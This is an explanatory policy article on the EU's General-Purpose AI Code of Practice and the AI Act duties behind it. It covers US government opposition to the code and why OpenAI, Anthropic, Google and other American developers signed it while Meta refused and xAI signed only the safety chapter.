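# How American AI developers answered the EU's general-purpose AI code while Washington opposed it

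## The code, the law behind it, and the American pledges that came before

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the code") is a voluntary document that shows developers of AI models how to meet their legal duties in the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published it on 10 July 2025. The duties come from the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, which applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose AI models can perform many kinds of tasks, and they include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. American companies build most of the strongest ones.

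The US government asked Brussels not to adopt the code in its current form, but most of the large American developers signed it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed one of its three chapters, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, refused to sign. Six months before the code came out, Washington had dropped its own modest rules for the same kind of model. European law may now be holding American companies to safety promises they first made to their own government. That depends on what the law requires, what the code adds to it and what signing changes, and press summaries often get these points wrong.

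### What the AI Act requires of model developers

In the Act's vocabulary, a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market is a "provider". Some duties fall on every provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* has a rough test for which models count, namely whether training took more than 10^23 computing operations. Under Article 53, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, these providers must:

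- write technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and hand it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers;
- give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect a rights holder's refusal to let others mine a work for data;
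- publish a summary of the content they used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are exempt from the two documentation duties. The exemption does not apply if the model carries systemic risk.

A foreign company must also appoint a representative inside the EU before it puts a model on the market there. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, a representative that has reason to think the company is breaking the Act must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why.

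"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, for instance to public health, public security or fundamental rights. The law presumes it in any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold the Commission is reviewing. Article 55, as given by artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds four duties for providers of such models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those from developing the model as well as from selling it. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

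That is almost the whole of Article 55. It doesn't list the risks, specify how much testing is required or define "adequate", so a company could read it in good faith and still not know whether its existing practice was enough.

### How the code turns the duties into measures

The EU addressed that vagueness through Article 56, which makes the AI Office responsible for getting codes of practice written. Those codes should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including the types of systemic risk and the procedures for managing them. Thirteen independent experts drafted the general-purpose AI code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They missed the statutory deadline of 2 May 2025 by about ten weeks. Torchio and Goodgeri (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*,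 describe the code as a tool to ease compliance while outside bodies develop the technical standards.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the code's three chapters contain twelve commitments: one on transparency, one on copyright and ten on safety and security.

Under the transparency chapter, signatories mainly fill in a standard Model Documentation Form with facts such as the model's size, its design, the sources of its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. Some entries go to companies that build on the model, and others go only to the authorities, on request. Signatories keep old versions of the form for ten years.

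The copyright chapter has more practical effect. Signatories promise to write a copyright policy, to collect only web content that they can lawfully access, without getting around paywalls, and to obey robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what automated crawlers may not copy. They also take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works, and name a contact for complaints. Every provider must also publish a summary of its training content, whether or not it signs the code, using a template that the AI Office wrote separately from the code.

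The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. For each model, it then examines at least four named risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It tests the model and may not go ahead unless it decides the remaining risk is acceptable. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model. The code is far more specific than the statute about deadlines. Article 55 requires incident reports "without undue delay", while the code requires a first report within two days if a model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days after a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's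 weights. The code is much less specific on the central question of how much risk is too much, because each company sets its own criteria and justifies them to the AI Office.

### What a signature gives and what refusal costs

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that they comply until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must assume it complies unless they can show otherwise. When the code came out, no such standard existed for general-purpose models, and the Commission had not yet requested one.

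The code does not create a presumption of conformity. Many summaries say it does, probably because the sentence about standards comes directly after the sentence about codes. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, settled the point in July 2026. In recital 41, the legislators wrote that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". They also clarified there what Articles 53 and 55 mean by an "approved" code, since it had been unclear who had to approve it and how. It is enough that the Commission has assessed the code as adequate.

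So when the AI Office asks how a company complies, a signatory can cite its signature and the steps it has taken under the code as evidence. The code states, however, that adherence is not conclusive proof of compliance.

The other benefits of signing come from European Commission policy. In its questions and answers for signatories, the Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the code, and it offers them "increased trust". It also promised that a company that had not implemented everything right after signing would not automatically count as having broken its commitments. There is no deadline for signing, and a signatory may withdraw at any time.

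A company may also leave out a chapter, but it then loses the benefit of signing for the duties that chapter covers. The Act provides for only one kind of partial signature, in which a provider without systemic-risk models limits itself to the Article 53 duties. xAI instead signed only the safety chapter. The Commission accepted this and notes in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that xAI will have to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

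A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the whole Act, including Articles 53 and 55, from the same dates and with the same fines. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission then assesses. The Commission expects it to report the measures it has taken and explain why they suffice, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the code. A company that rejects the code may therefore still have to measure itself against it. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models for evaluation, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. These demands take staff time and require more disclosure, but they are not penalties.

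Until July 2026 the Commission had another option against companies that refused to sign. Under the old Article 56(6), it could approve a code by an implementing act, a binding decision it takes with a committee of national governments, and give the code "general validity" across the EU. It was unclear what that meant, but on one reading the code would have become the only accepted way to comply, even for companies that hadn't signed. The Commission never used the power, and the Omnibus deleted it. The *Article 56* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the deleted sentence beside the new text, which could mislead readers checking the wording. The Commission can still write "common rules" of its own if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, but this code has passed its assessment, so signing is optional for now.

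### The fines

Article 101, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, sets the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Some coverage gives a much higher ceiling, such as the 7% of global revenue in PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance*. The Act's 7% ceiling is in Article 99 and applies to practices that the Act bans outright, not to the duties that the code covers.

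The Commission can impose a fine on four grounds, and in each case the company must have acted intentionally or negligently:

- it infringed the Act;
- it ignored a formal request for documents or information, or answered with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- it failed to carry out a measure that the Commission had requested, such as a step to reduce a risk;
- it denied the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

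A signatory that misses one of the code's commitments can be fined only if the lapse also breaches the Act, which the Commission would have to establish separately. When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, Article 101 requires it to consider commitments the company made in a code of practice, but does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. The Commission's guidelines treat them as a possible reason for leniency, which makes more sense for a company that kept its commitments than for one that signed and did nothing.

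The Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The timetable

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, find the code adequate |
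| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

For the first year, then, companies had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. The extra time for older models is of limited use to developers, because they replace their leading models every few months and each new one must comply from the day it reaches the market.

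Reports that the EU has "delayed the AI Act" refer to its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the duties of model providers, the dates those duties apply, or the 3% ceiling on fines. The Commission's powers over those providers began on 2 August 2026, as scheduled.

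### What Washington had before 2025

Before 2025 the United States had no federal statute comparable to Article 55. It had a set of promises and an executive order.

The promises came first. On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, among them IBM and Nvidia, joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI, which Musk had only just launched, never did. The companies agreed to:

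- test their models before release, with internal and outside testers, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- guard the weights of unreleased models against theft;
- make it easy for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways, such as watermarks, for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
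- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them;
- give priority to research on risks to society;
- build AI that helps with society's biggest problems.

The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any on the market in mid-2023. None of the eight commitments carried a penalty, and no agency was assigned to check compliance.

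Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, had legal force under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president make demands of industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, had to tell the federal government about the training, how they were protecting the weights and the results of their safety tests. The order did not require them to reach any particular level of safety or to hold back a model that did badly in tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reporting regular, but had not finished it when the administration changed.

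At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies from several countries, including Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define in it the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This goes further than anything in the 2023 White House commitments, and the code's safety chapter takes much the same approach.

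President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. He could not revoke the pledges, because they were the companies' own promises. Neither the companies nor the government ever formally withdrew them, and the 2023 text has no expiry date. The companies wrote that they intended to keep to it until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but they did not specify whose regulations would count.

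## Why the US government opposed the code, and what pressure it applied

On 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked the Biden order, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The code was still a draft, and his speech included much of the case that the administration later made against it.

### The case against European rules

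Vance argued that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and that restricting development now would unfairly benefit the companies already on top. His example was the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which he said left smaller firms to choose between endless legal bills and the risk of massive fines, and led some to block European users instead (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He invited other countries to follow the American model if it suited them. He also said that some foreign governments were reportedly thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that" (CBS News, *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*).

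The European laws Vance criticised by name in the speech were the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms deal with illegal and harmful content. He discussed AI regulation in general terms, although commentators often remember the speech as an attack on the AI Act.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was more specific on 30 July 2025 in *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), an event published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He objected to having one law for all of AI. He thought the Food and Drug Administration should regulate AI in medical diagnosis and the Department of Transportation should regulate it in vehicles, because they already know those industries. He also thought the AI Act was out of date, because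 the EU had started on it before today's language models existed and it still sorted AI into "high-risk, low-risk buckets". By his account, Brussels came up with the code when the Act proved hard to implement.

Some of that is right. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and legislators added the duties on general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The Politico article *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) makes the code look like an attempt to settle questions that legislators had failed to settle in early 2024. But the risk buckets belong to a different part of the Act and don't determine what a model developer has to do. Sector regulators also don't obviously cover the risks in the code's safety chapter. The FDA can check a diagnostic tool, but it has little reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone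 build a weapon. Kratsios seemed to accept this, since he wanted experts at the Department of Energy, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to do that testing.

He was dismissive of existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently end its control over its own future. He said the Biden administration had been "manically obsessed" with it and had based almost all of its AI policy on fear. But he described the risk as one of many things the government should work on, and he thought that testing whether models could help with weapons of mass destruction was an important federal job.

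The administration's AI Action Plan, which came out a week before he spoke, has a similar balance. In the copy of the text published as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the drafters concede that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and they recommend research into interpretability, control and evaluation. A supporter of the code could agree with all of that. The disagreement is over who has to act. The plan assigns this work to federal agencies, whereas the code and the AI Act put duties on the developers. (In 2026 the administration did make voluntary safety arrangements of its own with the largest companies.)

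Under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the Action Plan also criticizes burdensome regulations and vague international "codes of conduct" that it says promote cultural agendas at odds with American values. The bodies it lists include the United Nations, the OECD and the G7, which had agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The EU is not on the list, and the passage is not a reply to its code, although the plan appeared only thirteen days later. The plan recommends that American officials use their position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue for lighter approaches, a recommendation highlighted in the free-market R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. The recommendation does not advise companies on what to sign.

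### The letter of April 2025

The administration intervened directly through the US Mission to the EU, its diplomatic post in Brussels, which wrote to the Commission about the third draft of the code, published in March. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025), published by the news service MLex on 25 April, first reported the letter. It said the Mission had also written to several European governments and did not want the code adopted in its current form. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli), a Bloomberg report, said the Mission called the code excessively burdensome and offered to have its own technology experts explain further to the Commission.

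Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the letter. Politico obtained it, and MLex saw the detailed commentary that set out the American requests, so their accounts are the better guide to the wording. The central charge, as Haeck quotes it, was that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act". The Mission also told the Commission to improve the draft "to better enable AI innovation", borrowing a theme that the Commission had itself recently taken up. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice*, lists the changes it wanted:

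- more flexibility for companies;
- less prescriptive detail;
- a closer match with the AI Act;
- stronger protection of trade secrets;
- a clearer account of how the code relates to EU copyright law.

The Mission also suggested deleting some provisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act's entry into application* (2025). But it acknowledged improvements in the draft, according to *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* by STM, a publishers' association that was lobbying for stricter copyright rules.

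The American request was more complicated than the word "ditch" in Bloomberg's headline suggests. Bertuzzi describes it as a démarche (a formal diplomatic request) to pause the AI Act or at least deal with the flaws in the code. A later version of the Bloomberg story, *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, says the EU was asked to pause the Act's whole phased introduction unless it addressed the American concerns. That is a much bigger demand than dropping a voluntary document. But the Mission also suggested detailed amendments, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted the code gone. It seems likely that it expected to bargain over the text.

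Haeck found that the letter echoed complaints American technology companies and their lobby groups had been making for months. In February, an executive at Google's parent, Alphabet, had said that the draft went too far on copyright and third-party testing. That same month, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, had called the code "unworkable and infeasible." He had also said that the administration was ready to defend American technology companies, and that Meta would make sure the administration understood what the company was experiencing. The objections may still be right, but the letter is weak evidence that the government independently found the code flawed. The companies' opposition is also hard to reconcile with Vance's warning that regulation protects incumbents, since they are incumbents themselves.

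### How good were the objections?

The charge that the code adds to the Act is literally true. Article 55 doesn't require developers to bring in outside evaluators, and a recital mentions external testing only as one option, but the code's third draft devoted a whole commitment to outside assessors. CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, told Politico that the drafters had lost months to debates beyond the Act's agreed scope, including one about a proposal that legislators had explicitly rejected.

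But a code is meant to supply detail that the Act leaves out. The stronger American complaint is that some of the detail amounted to new policy, which legislators should have decided rather than thirteen appointed experts. That worry is reasonable even though signing is voluntary, because signatories get easier treatment from the regulator.

Some of those legislators had the opposite complaint about the draft. In March, a month before the American letter became public, current and former members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. Fortune published their letter, with a comparison of the drafts. Under the first two, companies were to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, along with threats to democracy such as disinformation or election interference. The third moved risks to democratic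 processes and fundamental rights onto a list "for potential consideration", which made considering them optional. The lawmakers called this "dangerous, undemocratic" and said they had never intended it.

Their textual argument is strong, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. But it doesn't refute the Mission's argument, because the drafters could have both added procedures the Act doesn't mention and made some of the risks it covers optional.

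There was little evidence in April 2025 about the effect on innovation, because the duties had not yet begun to apply. Vance's point about small firms and the GDPR is weak against the safety chapter, since the few developers that chapter covers are mostly very large or very well funded. His point is stronger against the transparency and copyright chapters, which smaller developers may also sign.

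The remaining complaint is that European rules fall mainly on American companies. This is probably true of the safety chapter, but the computing threshold is the same for everyone, and Brussels also wanted the French developer Mistral to sign. Virkkunen has insisted that the EU applies its technology rules consistently to companies from any country. The AI Act's duties for model developers do not depend on a company's nationality, so calling them discriminatory requires evidence that the Commission enforces them unevenly, and it had no power to enforce them in 2025.

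### How Brussels replied, and what changed in the text

The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter and continued with the code. It publicly defended the code as voluntary and said it would save signatories administrative work. The Brussels news agency Agence Europe headlined its report *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, had already said more generally that the EU "cannot transact on human rights" or on democracy and values to placate Washington.

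American pressure may have contributed to the code's delay. *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) attributes the missed May deadline to the need to align the code with the Commission's guidelines and to an effort to win over the major AI companies "amid pressure from the US government". The AI Office said that all stakeholders had asked for more time to comment. This was at least partly true. STM and other rights holders disliked the third draft for their own reasons, and Spain was among the governments calling for a comprehensive revision.

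The final text of July 2025 is shorter than the draft that the Mission criticised, with twelve commitments instead of eighteen. All six cuts were in the safety chapter, and most came from merging commitments. For example, the provisions on outside evaluators and on protection for staff who report problems are now part of other commitments. The final text only partly meets Alphabet's objection to third-party testing, because companies must still bring in outside evaluators unless they can show that a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or that they tried and failed to find someone qualified.

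The copyright chapter lost a more substantial measure. Under the third draft, signatories would have made reasonable efforts to find out how other parties had gathered the web data that signatories used for training. The final chapter covers the crawling that a company does itself or has others do on its behalf.

Five members of the Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, complained about other late changes. They alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute removals of public transparency elements and weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk, according to *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Under the final text, companies publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

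The final text moved partway back towards the lawmakers' position on fundamental rights. Companies now have to consider risks to fundamental rights and to society when they identify the systemic risks their model poses. But only the four named risks are compulsory for every model, and discrimination is not one of them. Axel Voss, one of the lawmakers, still thought the code narrowed the Act.

Most parties agreed on the direction of the changes. Benifei said the developers had "obtained important concessions". Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals than the first draft. CCIA's European arm still called the burden disproportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*.

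It is hard to say how much of this was Washington's doing, because the Mission and the companies asked for roughly the same changes. The companies could also press the Commission directly. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported on research by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business influence in Brussels, which accused large technology companies of pressing the Commission to weaken the code. CCIA replied that developers made up only 5 percent of the roughly 1,000 groups involved. That share is little evidence of whose objections carried most weight, because the Commission needed the developers, unlike the other participants, to sign the code.

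The Mission's larger request, to pause the whole Act, failed in 2025, although the idea had European support. DLA Piper describes a Polish-led initiative that summer to delay parts of the Act until technical standards were ready. The Omnibus of 2026 delayed the high-risk rules but not the duties behind the code. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act* reports that it followed nine hours of negotiation and a long run of business complaints about red tape. Critics saw this as Europe giving in to large technology companies.

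### The wider campaign against EU digital law

The letter was one episode in a larger dispute, and most of the threats in that dispute concerned other laws.

On 21 February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum, the White House's *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025), promising tariffs and other responses to foreign taxes, fines or regulations that were discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to transfer money or intellectual property from American companies. He told his trade officials to identify such practices and set up a process for American businesses to report them. The memorandum does not mention artificial intelligence. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Issues Directive to Prevent the Unfair Exploitation* (2025), names the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the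 largest platforms. But the memorandum's wording is broad enough to cover a future fine under the AI Act, and its reference to intellectual property resembles the Mission's later complaint about trade secrets.

In April, the same week news of the letter broke, the Commission fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million under the Digital Markets Act. A spokesman for the National Security Council called the fines "economic extortion". Meanwhile, Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, was writing to EU leaders about what he saw as restrictions on Americans' free speech.

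The US and the EU reached a framework trade agreement in late July. A week later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats in Europe a cable ordering a lobbying campaign against the Digital Services Act. The diplomats were to argue that the act placed undue restrictions on free expression and imposed costs on American companies. Reuters saw the cable, and PYMNTS's *State Department Orders Diplomats to Press for Changes to DSA* (2025) summarises it.

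The written version of the trade deal, a joint statement of 21 August 2025, commits both sides to addressing "unjustified digital trade barriers". In it, the EU also confirmed that it would not charge network usage fees, which would have made large online services pay telecoms operators for carrying their traffic. Neither the AI Act nor the code appears in the statement. Four days later, Trump threatened on Truth Social to impose substantial new tariffs on countries with digital taxes, digital services legislation or digital markets regulations, and to restrict their access to American chips. He did not name any country or list AI regulation, but two of his three categories match the names of EU laws.

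Washington singled out European companies and individuals in December 2025, after the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. On 16 December the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies in response to what it called discriminatory lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives. It named Mistral among the companies that had benefited from access to the American market. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. The best known was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the Digital Services Act. He had also overseen the Commission's work on the AI Act, but the State Department's complaint was about online speech.

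The administration did not cite the code in any of these measures, but they were still relevant to the code's enforcement. European officials deciding whether to confront an American AI developer knew that Washington had threatened tariffs over fines on other technology companies, and they had no assurance that it would treat an AI fine differently.

### Pressure on the companies

All the pressure described so far was on Brussels or on Europeans. There is no public evidence that anyone in the administration told an American developer not to sign the code, or threatened consequences if it did. Officials could have done so privately, but their public statements suggest they did not.

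At the July event, Kratsios's interviewer, Gregory Allen, pointed out that some American companies had already announced that they would follow the code, and asked how the administration saw this. Kratsios blamed the EU. He said Brussels had American companies "over the barrel of a gun", because a company that refused the code would face the more stringent and less defined AI Act. He said the companies wanted access to Europe's big market, and called the situation "very unfortunate". He didn't criticise the companies that were signing or suggest that the others should refuse.

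MLex reported the remarks the next day, along with a strong rebuttal from a former EU policymaker (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'*). On 1 August, when the Commission published the first list of signatories, Bertuzzi wrote that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). This most likely referred to what Kratsios had said two days earlier, not a new statement.

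His accusation confuses the code with the law, since the AI Act binds a company whether or not it signs the code. The Commission had warned companies that things could be more complicated for them if they didn't sign. That gave them a fairly strong incentive, and a company might well sign reluctantly because of it, but the warning fell well short of force.

The closest thing to direct pressure on companies over European law came from Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. On 21 August 2025 he wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. He warned them that they might be breaking American law if they censored Americans or weakened the security of Americans' data to satisfy a foreign government. He mentioned the Digital Services Act and two British laws, on online safety and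 on surveillance, but not the AI Act or the code. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the recipients. Most of the large American developers had signed the code by then.

As Ferguson's letter shows, officials who wanted to keep companies from signing the code could have looked for an American law that signing might break and written to the companies about it before August 2025. The administration instead went to the Commission and European governments, and let the companies decide for themselves.

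The companies may still have taken the political climate into account. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* argues that American developers had privileged access to the drafting and could refuse to sign as a way of signalling support for their government. The motive for a refusal is hard to establish from outside, and a company could equally refuse because it disliked the text. In *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025), an AI Office official said they had seen no change in the companies' attitude since the new administration took office. Kaplan's remarks in February also suggest that companies influenced the government at least as much as it influenced them, since Meta told Washington its objections to the code two months before Washington raised objections with Brussels.

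## The American firms that signed in full, and why

The AI Office official who saw no change in the American companies' attitude spoke to Kroet in May 2025, when the code was late and nobody had signed it. The official called the companies "very proactive". This was one unnamed person's impression, and the AI Office had an obvious interest in making signatures look likely because it needed them. The remark also described only how the companies behaved during the drafting, and a company can work hard on a draft because it wants to weaken it. The official couldn't say whether any of them would sign.

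Eight American companies did. Kroet, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, reported the first list of signatories, which the Commission published on 1 August 2025. The Americans on it were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, ServiceNow and WRITER. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build some of the world's most capable models. Microsoft and Amazon develop models too, and also sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services. IBM, ServiceNow and WRITER mainly sell AI tools to businesses. (xAI appears separately, because it signed only the safety chapter.)

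Many of the American firms that signed the full code had also made the 2023 White House commitments. Of the first seven companies to make those commitments, five signed the whole code. The other two are Meta, which refused, and Inflection, which had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. IBM also made the commitments and signed the code. Apple and Nvidia, which joined the White House commitments later, are not among the code's signatories, while ServiceNow and WRITER signed the code but never made the commitments.

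### The terms of a signature

To sign, a company sends the AI Office a form signed by someone with the authority to bind it, such as a senior executive. Kroet writes that companies with models already on the market needed to sign by 1 August 2025, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* only asks them to sign before then, so that the AI Office knows whom to expect.

Signing in full can commit companies to different things. The safety chapter is optional for a provider without systemic-risk models, and one that signs it anyway must specify which of its models the chapter will cover. The Commission's list does not show which of the smaller signatories signed the chapter voluntarily, so WRITER may have committed to much less than OpenAI.

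A signature also covers only the current text. The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any new version, so a company that signed the 2025 code has not agreed in advance to a stricter one.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote

In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, published on 11 July 2025, the day after the code came out, OpenAI announced that it intended to sign if the AI Board formally approved the current version. OpenAI did not explain this condition, but it presumably wanted protection against late changes to the text during the board's assessment. The condition made little difference. The Commission and the board found the code adequate on 1 August, and MLex's *AI Act’s code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025) lists OpenAI among the signatories published that day. OpenAI seems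 not to have considered the condition very important, since it left it out of an update added on 11 July to an older explainer, *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), which announced only its "decision to sign" and to use the code to demonstrate compliance.

Most of OpenAI's statement is about business. The company announced a "European Rollout" of its programme for working with governments, and it had already expressed interest in joining consortiums for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" (very large computing centres). It wanted to put ChatGPT into more schools, following a project with Estonia, and to help governments raise funds for start-ups. It also complained that regulation had too often received the most attention in Europe, and asked the EU to consider how EU rules affect the supply of energy and training data.

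OpenAI hoped to sell to European governments and to build with them, which probably gave it a good reason to be on friendly terms with their regulator. But it did not make its signature depend on any of these projects, including the data centres.

OpenAI also presented the code as a continuation of its own safety work. It cited its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, and the system cards it publishes with major models, which describe its tests and their results. It also cited its participation in the Seoul commitments of 2024 and claimed to have signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, but that was a statement by governments, and companies did not sign it.

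Anthropic announced later in July that it intended to sign, and it was much warmer about the code itself. It said the code advances "transparency, safety and accountability", principles it had long championed. It had already been arguing for rules requiring developers of the most capable models to document how they identify, assess and mitigate risks, and to be held accountable for doing so. It also said the safety frameworks in the code build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities.

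Anthropic's reservation was about flexibility. It had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times after seeing how it worked in practice. The latest revision, for example, clarified which kinds of attacker one of its security standards was meant to stop. Anthropic argued that the industry was still working out how to assess the risks in the code, and that different risks need different methods. This is a fair point, since a strict list of tests written in 2025 would probably have become outdated. But a company can also use flexibility to relax a rule that has become inconvenient, and Anthropic's statement doesn't offer a way to tell such a change from a justified one. Anthropic wanted bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum to help set evaluation standards. It called the Forum a "third-party" organisation, though the Forum is an industry group that Anthropic founded with Google,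 Microsoft and OpenAI.

Google was the least enthusiastic of the three. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at its parent company Alphabet, announced on 30 July that it would sign, the same day that Kratsios called the companies' position "very unfortunate". Walker thought the Act and the code together risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe. He had three specific worries:

- departures from EU copyright law;
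- steps that slow approvals;
- requirements that expose trade secrets.

The US Mission had raised copyright and trade secrets in its own comments on the third draft. Google signed despite agreeing with much of Washington's criticism, so its signature is poor evidence that the two disagreed about the text.

Publishers and other rights holders had also accused the drafters of violating EU copyright law, but they thought the code demanded too little of AI companies, while Google evidently feared it demanded too much. Walker's worry about approvals is less clear. The Act does not require developers to get the Commission's permission before releasing a model, so he may have meant the time a company needs for its own assessments and paperwork.

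Walker also wrote that AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to the European economy by 2034, and Anthropic cited an estimate of more than a trillion euros a year by the mid-2030s. Both companies used these estimates to argue for applying the code with a light touch, but the estimates don't show whether the code would increase or reduce AI's contribution.

In announcing their decisions, the three companies described the code as an extension of their own policies or as a condition of doing business in Europe. None mentioned the American government's objections to the code or the 2023 White House commitments, which European law may now have been enforcing.

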